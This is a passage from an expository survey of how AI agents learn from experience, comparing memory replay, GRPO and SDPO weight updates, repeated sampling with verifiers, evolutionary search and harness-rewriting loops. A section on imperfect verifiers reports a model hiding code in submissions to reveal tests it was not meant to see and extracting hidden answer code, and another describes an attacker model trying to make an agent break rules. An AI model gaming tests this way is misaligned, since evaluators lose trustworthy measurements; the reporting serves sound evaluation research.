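| 1 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 141 of 144 |
| 4 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 135 of 144 |
| 16 | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 14 of 144 |

After sixteen steps, the model gave most of the codes correctly but answered nearly everything else wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights affect many answers, so a change that produces "parvon-522" in one place can produce nonsense in another. Song and colleagues treat the sixteen-step update as a stress test, not as a setting anyone would use. They tried no setting between four and sixteen steps, and they trained on only one wording of each fact. A more careful method, such as one that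 also trained on reworded facts and unrelated text, might do much better.

Such a method would still have to compete with storing the text in a file. When the researchers did this, a keyword search found the right sentence for all 48 questions, and the smallest model then answered all 48 correctly. They also tested corrections, where a second sentence replaced the first code with a new one. After a weight update on the correction, the models gave neither code in any of the 72 cases. When the correction instead replaced the old sentence in memory, they gave only the new code in 68 of the 72.

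When the store contained both an outdated code and its correction, keyword search ranked the outdated one first in all 24 cases. But the correction was always among the top three results, so dates on the records would help here too. Correcting a code in the trained model would take another round of training, which would again risk forgetting.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers who claim a model "remembers" through its weights should compare it with an explicit memory, giving both the same information, questions and scoring, and reporting the resources each uses. Only six of the 24 papers they reviewed directly tested whether one stated fact or preference changed later behaviour, and all six introduced tests of assistants' memory rather than methods of updating weights. One author classified all the papers, but a few different judgements wouldn't change the overall pattern.

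Deletion is also harder, because the company can easily delete a whole adapter but not a single fact in it. If several customers share an adapter, one customer's information might appear in another's answers. Song and colleagues want developers to test for both problems before storing personal information this way.

### Two ways to train on attempts

Attempts that end in a reward give a training program far more to work with than one sentence does. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, learns by comparing attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent makes sixteen attempts at Monday's question and four give the right total. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average:

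Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

A successful attempt therefore has an advantage of +0.75 and a failed one has an advantage of −0.25. The program makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how far one group of attempts can shift the probabilities, so that a few lucky successes don't change the model too much.

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless query in a successful attempt gets the same boost as the query that revealed the cents. If all sixteen attempts fail with a reward of 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

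SDPO, or self-distillation policy optimization, was introduced by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and gives separate feedback on every token. Two copies of the model take part. The student makes an attempt as usual. The teacher then reads the student's attempt with extra information in its context, such as a successful attempt at the same task or an error message. Suppose this extra information reveals that German prices are in cents. Where the student wrote a query without dividing by a hundred, the teacher gives the division a high probability. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student will divide even without the extra information. In symbols, slightly simplified from *DemoPSD* (2026), the loss is:

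L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, z, y₍<ₜ₎) )

Here x is the question, y₍<ₜ₎ is the attempt up to token t, and z is the extra information that only the teacher has. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. SDPO can learn from sixteen failures if the feedback explains what went wrong. However, the teacher is limited by how well the model can use what is in its context.

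### Context and weights on the same tasks

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared GRPO, SDPO and in-context learning on the same task streams. Besides the library issues and database queries described earlier, they used 21 file-handling tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. There were 109 tasks across the four environments, and each environment's tasks were run in five random orders. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights. The agent was scored on sixteen attempts at each task before it learned from them. It then made more attempts at the same task, which gave it further experience but did not count towards its score.

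For in-context learning, the harness replayed transcripts of earlier attempts, without summarizing them, in a space of about 76,000 tokens. The researchers tried four policies, combining two choices. The harness kept either the best attempt from each round, even if it had failed, or at most one successful attempt per task. When the space was full, it either dropped the oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones. Keeping only successes and stopping when full worked best on average. The table gives success rates in percent, with this policy labeled "replay". The last column also shows the standard error, which indicates how much the mean might vary with other task orders.

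| Method | Library issues | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 ± 0.4 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 ± 0.3 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 ± 0.7 |
| Replay alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 ± 1.0 |
| Replay and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 ± 1.6 |
| Replay and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 ± 1.3 |

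Replay alone added more than 20 points and beat the baseline in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. GRPO alone added about 8 points and beat the baseline in 19. SDPO alone lowered the mean, almost entirely because of a 13-point loss on AppWorld, which shows that updates from an agent's own work can make it worse at that work.

The database tasks were the only ones where GRPO matched replay or did slightly better. This stream has 44 tasks, about twice as many as the others, so GRPO had longer to learn. Replay also helped little in this environment.

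These comparisons are between complete methods that used different amounts of computation. For each task, GRPO used 32 attempts and eight optimizer steps, while SDPO used 48 attempts and three steps. Replay alone also chose its transcripts from 32 attempts per task. The analyst's agent would normally get one attempt at each question, which a memory could store, but GRPO needs several attempts at the same question to compare.

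### Whether training adds to the best memory

Adding GRPO to the best replay policy raised the mean from 49.4% to 51.6%, but with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, the averages alone don't show whether GRPO helped. A better test compares the two methods on each task order. Adding GRPO changed the score by −0.6, +2.5, +0.4, +6.7 and +2.3 points on the five orders, so more than half of the total gain came from one order. These differences are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −1 to +6 points.

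GRPO improved on replay in 14 of the 20 combinations of environment and order, did worse in five and tied in one. A fair coin gives at least 14 heads in 20 tosses about 6% of the time, and these results are weaker evidence than 20 separate tosses because the same tasks appear in all five orders. GRPO helped in all five orders in ScienceWorld and in four out of five on both the library issues and the database. On AppWorld, where replay alone already succeeded 78% of the time, it helped in only one. GRPO probably helps in some environments and does harm in others, which an average across environments hides.

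The evidence that GRPO can improve on a worse memory is stronger. GRPO raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% with the memory policy that kept failed attempts and stopped adding when full, and scores rose in all 20 combinations. However, the harness could reach 49.4% without any training by leaving out the failures. Filtering the transcripts this way is also much cheaper than training.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also chose the best of their fourteen methods after seeing the results, which tends to favour a method that scored well by chance. However, they ran the same combination in two other environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, and adding GRPO to replay raised the score by 6.4 and 4.3 points. They used only one task order in each environment, but GRPO helped in both. GRPO probably adds a few points to a good memory, and replay accounts for most of the improvement.

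### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

The transcripts of the attempts suggest that replay helps by reducing how much the agent has to explore. With earlier work in its context, the agent spent less time searching the library's code and looking around the laboratory. On AppWorld, it almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation, because the earlier transcripts already contained commands that worked. Its attempts became shorter, and many more of them finished before the step limit.

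But the agent also stopped checking things it couldn't learn from earlier transcripts. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without first running any query. In the last task of one stream, the agent without replay ran a query in all sixteen attempts, while the agent with replay ran none. The garden-tool agent could likewise stop checking the rows after reading several transcripts in which German prices were in cents, and so miss Wednesday's conversion.

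Adding GRPO restored some of the checking but not the repeated exploration. On the database tasks, the share of attempts that ran a query fell at first, as it did with replay alone, then recovered as training continued. One AppWorld task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In one attempt with replay alone, the agent asked three roommates for $31.25 each and submitted immediately. With GRPO added, it calculated 119/4 = 29.75, requested that amount, and read the requests back before submitting. All sixteen attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with ten with replay alone.

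Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that this is because GRPO rewards whole attempts that succeed, and successful attempts often include checks. They suggest that SDPO's teacher has less need to check because it already has the solution or the feedback in its context. Training may then teach the student to skip checks too, even though the student lacks that information. This would explain why SDPO mostly failed to restore the checking.

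The transcripts also don't establish that checking caused the extra successes. In the electricity task, the replay attempt failed because of bad arithmetic, and reading back a request for $31.25 might not have revealed the mistake. In one database task, the agent with replay and GRPO ran a query in all sixteen attempts and succeeded twice, while the agent with replay and SDPO never ran one and succeeded six times. An experiment that forced or prevented the checks would separate their effect from everything else that GRPO changed.

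Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested some of the trained agents with only the new weights or only the stored transcripts. With one of the policies, the full agent solved 43.8% of attempts on the library issues, compared with 32.1% with only the new weights and 23.6% with only the transcripts. On AppWorld, the new weights without the transcripts did worse than the original model. These agents had already seen the tasks, so the scores may include remembered answers. Still, the AppWorld result suggests that weights trained alongside a memory can come to depend on it. A company that trained its agent this way couldn't safely assume that the agent would still work after someone cleared its stored transcripts.

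### When weight updates did better

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow a set of rules, such as never revealing a codeword, while another model tried to make it break them. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker could send up to three messages, which it adjusted based on what had worked before. A program checked each reply against the rules.

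The untrained model resisted 27.2% of the attacks. With a record of earlier attacks and their outcomes in its context, it resisted 24.1%, so the record didn't help. Training with SDPO raised this to 75.2% by the end of the stream. PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward where GRPO compares attempts, reached 49.0%. These final scores cover scenarios that the model had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet seen, SDPO averaged 61.2% and the in-context method 28.3%, so SDPO's advantage didn't come only from memorization.

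SDPO also led to less forgetting. The average drop from a group's best score to its final score was 4.2 points, compared with 8.9 for the in-context method. Forgetting can also happen with a memory of limited size, because the harness drops old records to make room for new ones.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement with Mirtaheri and colleagues. In their environments, earlier work reveals facts and procedures that later tasks need again, such as the layout of a database. In the attack scenarios, the rules change each time, so an old record contains few useful facts. The model needs a habit of putting its instructions above the user's requests in every reply, and training seems better suited than memory to forming one.

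Fallah and colleagues also used a weaker in-context method than Mirtaheri and colleagues did. Its log of attacks and verdicts was limited to 20,000 tokens and left out the model's own replies, even the successful ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed almost four times as much space and got their best results by replaying complete successful attempts. Fallah and colleagues therefore showed that training beat their particular log, but a better memory might have narrowed the gap.

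It is harder to explain why SDPO did better in Fallah and colleagues' experiments than in Mirtaheri and colleagues'. Fallah and colleagues reused each attempt in up to 50 updates, and when they discarded attempts after one update, SDPO's final score fell to 45.3%. Mirtaheri and colleagues used each group of attempts for a single SDPO step, so their version may have had too little training. Their attempts were also much longer, up to 40 turns in some environments, which may make it harder for a teacher to give useful corrections.

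Fallah and colleagues also made training more practical. They used SDPO and PPO, which need only one attempt per attack, and left out GRPO because it needs a group of attempts at the same task. The agent ran on one graphics processor while training ran on another, and an optimizer step took five to ten seconds, compared with 30 to 60 seconds for a scenario. Training therefore didn't slow the agent down, but it required a second processor, which a text file of notes doesn't.

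### What a small model can settle

Qwen3.5-9B improved by 20 points with its weights unchanged, so an agent can benefit from experience without training. Adding SDPO to the best replay policy didn't raise the mean, so combining weight updates with context doesn't always help. But these results come from one model. They can't establish which method would do best with another, and there are reasons to expect the methods to compare differently.

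A stronger model has fewer errors left to correct. TT-SI raised the score on one test by 5.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but by 3.0 points for one with 7 billion. A stronger model may also keep checking its work when it has old transcripts to rely on, so GRPO would have less to restore. SDPO might instead benefit from a stronger model, because its teacher must use hints well, and Hübotter and colleagues report that self-distillation works better with stronger models.

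How long an agent has been in use could matter as much as the model's size. Under the policies that kept failures as well as successes, the space for replay held transcripts from only about three to six of the earlier library issues. An agent that has worked for a year would have far more experience than fits, and weights don't run out of room in the same way. But such an agent would probably search condensed notes rather than replay raw transcripts, and Mirtaheri and colleagues deliberately left that kind of memory out of their comparison.

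## Sampling and searching within a single task

The company can also improve the garden-tool agent's answer to Monday's question by paying for more computation, even before the agent has any experience to store or train on. The size of the improvement depends on how often the model already gets such questions right and how reliably the harness separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Forms of extra computation

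| Method | What goes in | What the harness scores | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The question | Nothing | One answer, after more intermediate steps |
| Voting | The question, several times | Nothing, but it counts matching answers | The most common answer |
| Best-of-N | The question, N times | Each finished answer | The answer with the highest score |
| Tree search | The question and the steps taken so far | Unfinished attempts as well as finished ones | The best sequence of actions found |
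| Evolutionary search | A task description and a starting program | Every new program | The best program found |

When a model reasons for longer, it tries an approach, looks for mistakes and perhaps starts over within one attempt. Models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much of this training's benefit comes from the extra length. On the hardest questions in the MATH mathematics test, the training added 6 percentage points when the answers stayed the same length. It also taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points at 30 times the cost.

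Voting requires answers that the harness can compare. It can compare totals for German revenue, but not ten written reports on German sales, which will all differ. Voting also fails if most attempts make the same mistake, such as overlooking the cents. It is still a strong method where it applies. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that on AIME, a mathematics competition, a vote among five or ten answers outscored more elaborate arrangements of model calls designed by search programs.

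Best-of-N uses a verifier to pick an answer instead of counting how often each one appears, so a correct answer can be chosen even if it appears only once. Because the verifier has to judge finished answers, the harness must run every bad attempt to the end.

Tree search can abandon an attempt early. The agent tries a few possible first queries, scores the situation each one leads to, and continues from a promising one. Since no test can check a half-finished analysis, the score is usually an estimate from a model. Always continuing from the highest score would neglect branches that the agent has hardly tried, so many programs use a rule called PUCT, which comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. In the version that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the harness continues from the state s with the highest value of:

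Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best result so far from s, and P(s) is higher for states that rank well among those already found. T is the number of expansions so far and n(s) is the number from s and its descendants, so the second term grows for states the search has explored little. The constant c sets the weight of this term. Most game programs use the average result for Q, but the best result matters more when the goal is to find one excellent solution.

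Tree search over actions also requires a way to return to an earlier state. The garden-tool agent can do this after reading from the database, but it can't unsend an email to a customer.

Evolutionary search avoids this problem by working on whole programs. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Its harness keeps a database of scored programs. It repeatedly puts some of them into the model's context, asks for an improved version, runs the result and stores it with its score. One task was to place 26 circles in a square without overlap so as to maximize the sum of their radii. Finding a good packing is hard, but a program can check any proposed one instantly.

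Keeping only the best program would soon fill the database with near-copies of it. *CreativeBench* (2026) reports one run of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with settings that guard against this. The harness kept up to 1,000 programs on five separate "islands", moved a tenth of them between islands every 50 generations, and filtered out new programs almost identical to old ones.

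### How often at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose the agent answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one correct answer, which researchers call coverage, is:

C(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give 65% and thirty give 96%.

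This formula holds for a single task. Coverage for a set of tasks is the average of the coverage for each task. Putting the average p into the formula overstates it whenever some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent solves half of the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half. The average p is 10%, which would give 88% coverage after 20 attempts. The true figure is 49%, because the agent solves nearly all of the first half and none of the second.

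In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let a model try real software issues up to 250 times. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The extra attempts helped less than they would have if every issue had been equally hard, in which case 20 attempts would have solved 97%.

Unequal difficulty also explains why these curves are usually close to straight lines when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. A task with success probability p per attempt takes around 1/p attempts. If about as many tasks need between 10 and 100 attempts as need between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of additional tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* calls this logarithmic returns, and points out that brute-force sampling produces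 much the same chart as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A straight line is therefore poor evidence that a model is using its extra computation cleverly.

But some ways of using a fixed amount of computation work better than others. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell and colleagues matched the method to the difficulty of each mathematics question and needed about a quarter of the computation that best-of-N used. On questions where a small model sometimes succeeded, extra computation could make it outperform a model 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, a larger model was a better use of computation.

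### A budget for open mathematical problems

More recent evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of them, and AI companies have announced solutions to several. But companies rarely announce their failures, so no one can work out a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave each model one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures chosen in advance, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

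A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at costs of $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
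| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If all 61 conjectures had been equally hard, about three attempts at each would have solved around twelve. Instead, Astra solved two of them every time and never solved most of the others. These extra attempts varied in budget and set-up, so the rates are rough, but the conjectures clearly differed in difficulty.

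They were also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is about eleven times as much money for three more conjectures, and one of those, problem 1, was only slightly over the original budget. Astra disproved it during the benchmark run for $405. The harness allowed the overspending because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs using an older model's lower prices. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and didn't count the solution.

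The other conjectures may still be solvable despite these failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. The success probability p depends on the model and its budget, and a better model can raise p from nearly zero to a level that makes repeated sampling worthwhile.

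### When the verifier makes mistakes

Lean comes close to a perfect verifier. On most tasks, the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which limits how much repeated sampling can achieve.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and wrongly accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. The harness draws answers until the verifier accepts one. On each draw, the answer is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the verifier rejects it, the harness simply draws again. The probability that the first accepted answer is right is therefore:

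p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or 69%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but what it accepts is no more likely to be right:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer, perfect verifier | Right answer, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 30 | 96% | 68% |
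| 100 | Over 99.9% | 69% |

A verifier that catches 95% of wrong answers still accepts many of them, because the agent produces nine wrong answers for every right one. On a harder question, with p = 0.01, only 17% of first accepted answers would be right. For 95% of first accepted answers to be right, f would have to be below about 0.006 for the easier question and 0.0005 for the harder one. So a search needs a more reliable verifier on tasks that take more attempts.

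The formula also treats f as the same for every wrong answer. If most of the agent's wrong totals include cancelled orders, and the verifier never checks for them, f is close to 1 for that question even if it is low on average. If the verifier gives scores, choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can be worse than taking the first acceptable one, because each extra answer is another chance for a wrong one to score too high. Brown and colleagues found that voting and learned verifiers stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though coverage kept rising.

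An agent can also raise f by looking for ways to pass the test without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had trouble with this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it was not supposed to see. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

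When METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, which is beyond what its tasks can measure. When it discarded them, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The cheating may also depend partly on the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks.

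Adamczewski and Bloom prepared for the possibility that a model might redefine a term to make a conjecture trivially true, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Their checker runs in a separate container from the agent. It compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof.

These precautions keep false proofs out, but the checker also rejects correct arguments that the model can't write in Lean. Epoch AI cites another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model found an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a known result missing from Lean's library. The Erdős scores may therefore understate what the models can do in mathematics.

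### Is evolutionary search better than plain sampling?

Evolutionary systems have many parts, and researchers rarely test whether the parts help. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of this kind, with two simple methods. One samples programs from the model and keeps the best. The other samples a set of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and asks for more. Each method had a budget of $20 of model use per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work.

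Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. Both simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another set of runs might rank the methods differently. A $20 search is also short, so these results don't show whether selection becomes more valuable over a longer one.

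How people set up the problem made more difference. With its default prompt, which includes expert advice on packing circles, ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. On another problem, a bound called the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Some of the credit for a mathematical result found by an AI system may therefore belong to the person who decided what it should search.

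### Training the model during the search

All these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. TTT-Discover, the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, updates them while the search is going on, so the model learns from its own attempts at a single problem. In each of 50 rounds:

1. The harness uses PUCT to choose earlier solutions as starting points.
2. The model writes 512 new programs from them, in eight groups of 64.
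3. A scoring program runs each one, and the harness stores the results.
4. A training program updates a LoRA adapter, making the best programs in each group more probable.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a run cost around $500.

The update differs from GRPO because a company that wants one fast program doesn't care about the average. Suppose four programs score 0, 0, 8 and 10. GRPO subtracts the average, 4.5, and gives advantages of −4.5, −4.5, +3.5 and +5.5, so the second-best program gets nearly as much encouragement as the best. TTT-Discover instead aims to increase log E[e^(βR)], where R is the score, E stands for the average and a larger β puts more weight on the top scores. The advantage of each program is:

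A = e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1

This leaves out a term that keeps the model from drifting too far from its original weights. With β = 1, the four advantages are about −1, −1, −0.5 and +2.5. Training now makes the second-best program less likely and moves the model towards the best. The method adjusts β during training, because a high value early makes training unstable and a low value later makes the advantages vanish.

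Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model, which is the same number of attempts:

| Problem | Best human | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Graphics-processor program, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Production-planning contest, million points (higher is better) | 847.7 | 772.4 | 848.4 |
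| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Plain sampling beat both the best human result and AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 on the Erdős problem, which fits what Gideoni and colleagues found. But it fell far short of the best human result on TriMul, the graphics-processor program. A fast version of TriMul combines many improvements, and a model that starts from scratch each time would have to make them all in one attempt.

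The researchers then removed parts of the method on TriMul, keeping the number of attempts the same:

| Training | Starting from scratch | Building on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Towards a higher average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Towards the best scores | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The figures are runtimes in microseconds. Building on earlier programs made the largest difference, and training hardly helped without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also added little, while training towards the best scores cut the runtime by another 42%. Each figure is the runtime of the best program from one run, and a lucky program early on can change the rest of the search, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training also uses computation beyond the 25,600 attempts.

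TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's bound on a second mathematical inequality and didn't beat the best human program on another graphics-processor task. It also needs a score that rises gradually because, like GRPO, it learns nothing when every attempt scores zero. That rules out Lean proofs of open conjectures, for which nearly every attempt fails.

Even the winning scores were only a proxy for what people wanted. Experts who reviewed the TriMul program noted that it stores numbers at lower precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause errors in full-scale use. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal program warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insights.

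*Evolving in Thought Space* tries to make this cheaper. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can fail because the idea was bad or because the code had a bug, and a single score doesn't show which. Their system trains only a small model, with eight billion weights, to describe a proposed change in words, and a larger model with fixed weights writes the code. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, this scored 83.19, compared with 83.72 for training the large model directly, and cost about 58% less.

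With a stronger model writing the code, the score rose to 91.89, above the best human program's 89.10. OpenEvolve scored 78.36 with the same model, but it had 500 attempts and the new system had 3,840, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the lead came from training.

TTT-Discover gives the company a good program, after which the trained weights are no longer needed. Song and colleagues class it as improvement under a reliable reward, and such improvement doesn't show that an assistant could learn a customer's preferences the same way. The programs for TriMul also ran well on types of processor not used in training. That makes the programs more useful, but the model might be no better at a different problem.

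### Whether cost limits the gains

The computation spent on training benefits every user, but a search needs new computation for each task. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that AI progress will therefore slow. He finds that reinforcement learning mostly helps by letting models use longer reasoning, and that the training itself scales badly. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more computation per question raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training would have to increase 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

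Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more computation per use but questions both the 10,000 figure and how long the cost will last. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the computation axis, and a better training algorithm can steepen the curve. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance also falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer one needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, so costs may be falling more slowly than these figures suggest.

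Both could be right, since Ord is mainly concerned with the best performance available at any time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both trends in the same price data. Much of the progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models, while the price of reaching any given score fell fast.

Agents may be becoming more expensive relative to the people who could do the same work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of a task by the time it takes a person. At their cheapest, the agents he looked at cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. Agents that could do longer tasks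 also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this only moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, because he read the figures off a chart with few models and METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* takes the opposite view of progress in 2025. It argues that a task that takes a person ten times as long should use about ten times as many tokens, which is no more wasteful than paying an engineer for ten hours instead of one. Cost becomes a limit only if agents use more computation per hour of human work. Ord's hourly measure already accounts for task length, so the disagreement is about how computation per hour of human work has changed. Redwood's charts use invented numbers to illustrate the argument, and Ord's data are thin. Measuring what successive models cost on tasks of the same length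 would do much to settle the disagreement.

Cheaper computation will help most where the verifier is reliable. If costs fall tenfold in a year, the garden-tool company can make 100 attempts for the price of ten. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right. With a perfect verifier, the extra attempts would raise the company's chance of getting a right answer from 65% to nearly 100%. With a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in twenty, they would raise it from 55% to 69%, and further price cuts would add almost nothing.

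## Search that rewrites the agent's own prompts, tools and code

The garden-tool company can also search for a better agent. A harness is made of text and code, so a language model can propose changes to it, and the company can test each change on questions with known answers. Unlike a good query, which helps with one question, a good change to the agent helps with every later question for as long as the company keeps it.

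### The loop

Suppose the analyst has checked the answers to 20 old questions. A search program then works as follows:

1. It runs the agent on the questions and saves the transcripts and the score, say 12 out of 20.
2. It chooses a version of the agent to change, known as the parent. At first there is only one.
3. A language model, the proposer, reads the parent's transcripts and writes a changed version, or child. The change might be an instruction to look at sample rows, a stored fact about cancelled orders, or a tool that lists each branch's price units.
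4. The program runs the child on the questions and scores it.
5. It keeps or discards the child.
6. It goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out. The company then uses the version with the highest score.

AlphaEvolve follows nearly the same steps to find a circle packing, but scoring an agent takes much longer because it requires a complete attempt at every task. Testing 80 versions on 60 tasks each takes 4,800 attempts. Using fewer tasks saves money but makes the scores noisier, and the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than that version's true average.

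The proposer may also write answers to the 20 questions into the agent's instructions, so the company needs other questions to test whether the agent has improved. A change can help with new questions while breaking something that used to work. In step 5, *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) therefore keeps a change only if the agent retains its earlier abilities.

### Why keep a weaker version?

The simplest rule for step 2 is to always change the best version so far. This fails when an improvement takes two changes and the first one lowers the score. For example, a tool that lists price units might distract the agent until a later version adds an instruction on when to use it. If the program has discarded the version with the tool, the proposer must find both changes at once. Many systems therefore keep an archive of weaker versions and sometimes choose a parent from it.

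GEPA, a method for improving prompts that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps every prompt that does best on at least one task, even if its average score is low. One prompt might be best on German prices and another on cancelled orders, and a later prompt can combine them. Agrawal and colleagues tested the final prompts on questions left out of the search and reported that GEPA needed far fewer attempts than GRPO.

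### EvoTest: revising the agent between games

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to text adventure games from the Jericho collection. The player types commands such as "unlock door with key", and the game describes what happens. In the paper's benchmark, J-TTL, an agent plays the same game 50 times from the same starting position, with up to 110 commands each time. The score is the total points from all 50 attempts divided by the maximum possible, so a score of 1 would require perfect play from the first attempt.

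One model, the actor, plays the games. After each game, a second model, OpenAI's o3, reads the transcript and proposes revised versions of the actor's harness. It can change the prompt, a memory of commands that earned points, settings such as how much the actor's outputs vary, and small programs that summarize progress and consult the memory.

To choose the version for the next game, EvoTest uses a rule called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It picks the version a with the highest value of:

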